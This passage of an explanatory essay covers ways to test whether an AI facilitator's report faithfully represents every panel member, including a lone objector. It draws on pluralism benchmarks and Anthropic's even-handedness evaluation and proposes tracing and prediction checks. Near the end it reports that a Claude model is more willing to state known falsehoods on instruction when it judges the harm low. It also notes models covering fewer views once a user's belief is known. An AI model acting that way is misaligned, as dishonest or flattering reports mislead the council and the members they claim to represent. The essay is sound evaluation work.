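People wrote all the statements in those two studies. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge text written by AI. An answer has Overton pluralism, a term from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), if it includes every reasonable view on a question. In the study, 1,208 Americans each wrote down their own views on three of 60 questions, which covered subjects such as gun control, religion and family. For each question, they then read answers from eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how far each answer represented their perspective.

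Participants also voted on one another's statements, and a program grouped people who had voted alike. The researchers counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of groups it covered, averaged over the questions. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. The score was only 0.69 even when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models' answers covered it.

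These figures don't show how much an AI facilitator would leave out. The models answered general questions without access to the participants' views, whereas a facilitator can read everyone's messages. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers offer a second score that weights each view by the number of people who hold it. In their gun-control example, an answer covers two of six views, held by about 61% and 5% of participants. It scores 0.33 if all views count equally and about 0.66 with weights. On the high street, a report that covered the other two camps but left out the lone objector would score 0.67 without weights and 0.92 with them. Anyone testing for lost outlier views should use the unweighted score.

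Even the unweighted score could miss the front-door objection. The program would probably put a person with a unique view into the nearest larger group, where one low rating would barely change the average. The definition of a reasonable view also requires some supporting evidence or agreement from a sizeable part of the population, and the objector might have neither.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Fu and colleagues noticed that model judges were usually asked to estimate whether a whole answer represented one person's view. This puts an answer that covers several views at a disadvantage, so they asked instead whether it contained at least one perspective that matched the person's. Their question is the right one for a report on twelve people. The usual, stricter question is better for the paragraph about the objector, because that whole paragraph should represent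 the objector's view.

A text can also seem neutral because it leaves views out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study in which 10,007 Americans judged which party each answer in a pair of AI answers favoured. Among the seven models in both studies, those that represented more views tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish this, but the explanation is plausible. For example, a report saying that the panel "weighed access against amenity" would offend nobody, but it wouldn't represent anyone's view.

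### Paired prompts

Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness without asking people on either side to judge the replies. Its November 2025 evaluation used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of text from opposing positions, such as a persuasive essay for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

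Newer Claude models seem to behave much the same. In its June 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and safety of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that both models perform similarly to earlier ones on bias and integrity, a category that includes political even-handedness.

To check the grading, Anthropic had other models grade some of the replies. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. This shows the models grade consistently with one another, but they could share the same errors, for instance if they all give higher grades to the same style of argument.

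In an appendix, Anthropic explains that some of the disagreements arose because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only remarked that the issue was complex and that people differed, without doing what the user had asked. A grader like this might accept "one member raised other concerns" as a fair account of the front-door objection.

Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, but paired prompts can't show whether it does. Two essays can be equally long, confident and well argued, yet describe beliefs that nobody holds. The paired-prompt evaluation also covers only two sides and single replies, whereas the high-street panel has three camps and its report goes through several drafts.

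The method is still useful for catching favouritism towards the majority. An organiser could run the facilitator again after replacing the objector's message with one that is just as muddled but supports the closure:

> It's everybody's road and always has been. The drivers only pass through it, so how can they fill it when it isn't theirs to fill? And you can't just vote to let them, twelve of us or twelve thousand. Nobody would park in my front room.

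If the facilitator gives this message a careful paragraph but drops the original, it is treating the two differently because of the side they take. Something similar could happen if the facilitator knows the council favours the closure. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user's belief is revealed.

### When people approve of a view they never held

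The simplest check is to ask members whether the report includes their view, but their responses may mostly show whether they like the report. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 political issues. Among other things, participants said whether they approved of an answer, whether it was fair and whether it included their view. These ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers treat them as measures of one underlying attitude, approval influenced by people's politics.

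Some answers argued for only one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated answers that took their own side about 0.75 on average and balanced answers just under 0.70. The balanced answers also made their side's case, so people liked the one-sided answers partly because they left out the other side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer. Fairness ratings differed by no more than two points on average, so asking about fairness reduces this problem.

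Stray and colleagues didn't check whether the one-sided answers contained reasons participants hadn't thought of, so their results are only indirect evidence that an objector might approve a steelman because it flatters them.

Disapproval can also mislead. The member who wanted to keep hostel residents off the street might reject an accurate sentence about that demand because it looks bad in print. An organiser who relied only on the member's approval would have to cut the sentence.

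A better check is to trace each claim in the account to a sentence in the member's message. Part of the front-door steelman would come out like this:

| Claim in the steelman | Source in the message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The council looks after the road. | "The council only looks after it" | Stated |
| You can't give away what you only look after. | None, but the step to "isn't theirs to shut" needs something like it | Possibly implied |
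| It takes more than twelve people to give the road up. | "twelve of us or twelve thousand" | Conflicts with the message |
| Someone independent should hear the case. | None | Added |

The mismatch in the third row is easy to miss when reading only the steelman. The steelman suggests that a bigger vote might be enough, whereas the objector seems to have ruled out even a vote of twelve thousand. Tracing doesn't depend on whether the objector is pleased, so it supports keeping an accurate sentence even if its author would like to disown it. But it can miss a change of emphasis, since every claim can have a source even when the facilitator has turned a passing remark into the main point.

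The organiser could also ask the objector to pick out their own view from four paragraphs of similar length and polish. One would be the account under test, and the others would change a reason, change the conclusion or soften the objection. If the objector prefers a version in which no hearing would make the closure acceptable, the steelman misrepresents their view, even if they liked it when they read it on its own. An objector who guesses has a one-in-four chance of picking the tested version, so a second set of four would make the result more convincing.

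To test how carefully an objector reads a draft before approving it, the organiser could add a claim the objector never made, such as the old legal saying about highways, and see whether they cross it out. If they don't, their approval is weak evidence that the rest of the draft is faithful to their view. The organiser should tell members from the start that drafts may contain deliberate mistakes, which would also encourage them to read closely.

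Another test measures what the account conveys to someone else. Before the facilitator writes anything, the objector answers a few questions about what they would accept. Someone who has read only the finished report then predicts those answers. A reader who has understood the objection should be able to say, for example, whether a trial closure would satisfy the objector. This is close to the questioning Caplan had in mind, and it works for a view with only one holder.

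### A test for the high-street panel

An organiser could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before the facilitator starts, each member answers six yes-or-no questions about what they would accept.
2. One person lists the claims in every message and another checks the list.
3. They trace every claim in the draft report to a message, then work out coverage and validity for the whole report and for each member.
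4. Each member rates the account of their own view from 1 to 7, then tries to pick it out from altered versions.
5. Someone from outside the panel reads the report and predicts the members' answers to the six questions.
6. The organiser runs the facilitator again with the objector's message reversed.

Suppose the panel tries this on three draft reports. One is a short summary that leaves out the objector, one contains the steelman, and one contains the objection with only its wording tidied (the second rung on the ladder of repairs). The other eleven members make a total of 15 claims, which all three drafts report correctly. **The figures below are invented**, except for the number of claims made by the objector (five) and in the steelman (ten).

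| Check | Short summary | Steelman | Tidied wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, whole report | 15/20 = 0.75 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| Validity, whole report | 15/15 = 1.00 | 20/25 = 0.80 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| Objector's claims covered | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claims in the objector's paragraph with a source | No paragraph | 5 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Objector's rating (1 to 7) | 1 | 7 | 5 |
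| Objector picks it out of four versions | Not tested | No | Yes |
| Outsider's correct predictions about the objector | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reversed message gets similar treatment | No | Yes | Yes |

Half of the objector's paragraph has no source in their message, even though the objector likes the steelman best and a validity of 0.80 seems acceptable. The predictions show how this could mislead the council. In this example, the objector would accept a speed limit or a closure that every resident had agreed to. They would reject a trial summer, a closure after an independent hearing, one that most of the town had voted for, and one that compensated the shops.

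Someone who had read only the steelman would probably get the speed limit, the unanimous agreement and the compensation right. But the steelman rules out only a decision by the council to take the road away "for good", ends with a proposal for a hearing and implies that twelve votes are too few, so the reader would wrongly expect the objector to accept the trial, the hearing and the town vote. Getting three answers out of six right is no better than tossing a coin, and a reader of the short summary could do no better either.

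The tidied version misleads the reader on one point. It says a vote can't change anything "however many people take part", so the reader predicts that the objector would refuse even if everyone agreed. The original message was unclear on this point, so the facilitator has to ask the objector.

The organiser could set a minimum for each check instead of averaging these results into a single mark, which could let a high rating from the objector make up for the added claims. A draft would fail if it left out a member's main claim, or if it attributed a claim to a member without a source in what the member wrote or later confirmed.

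People should do at least the tracing and the predictions. A model could draw up the first list of claims, but it predicts a particular person's reaction poorly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each participant's written view and some of their other ratings, and asked it to predict how well the participant would feel an answer represented them. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, hardly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings. But it ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as people did, so a developer could use it to choose between models.

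A facilitator shouldn't certify its own report either. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to say something it knows is false if it judges the harm to be low. If a council told such a model to end every report with "All members' views are included", readers couldn't rely on that sentence as proof.

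For twelve people, the whole test might take an extra hour or two. With 1,000 responses, the organiser would have to check a sample, and a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing any particular response. The organiser should therefore also check every response that contains a claim nobody else made, because if the report omits that claim, the council won't learn of it from the other responses.
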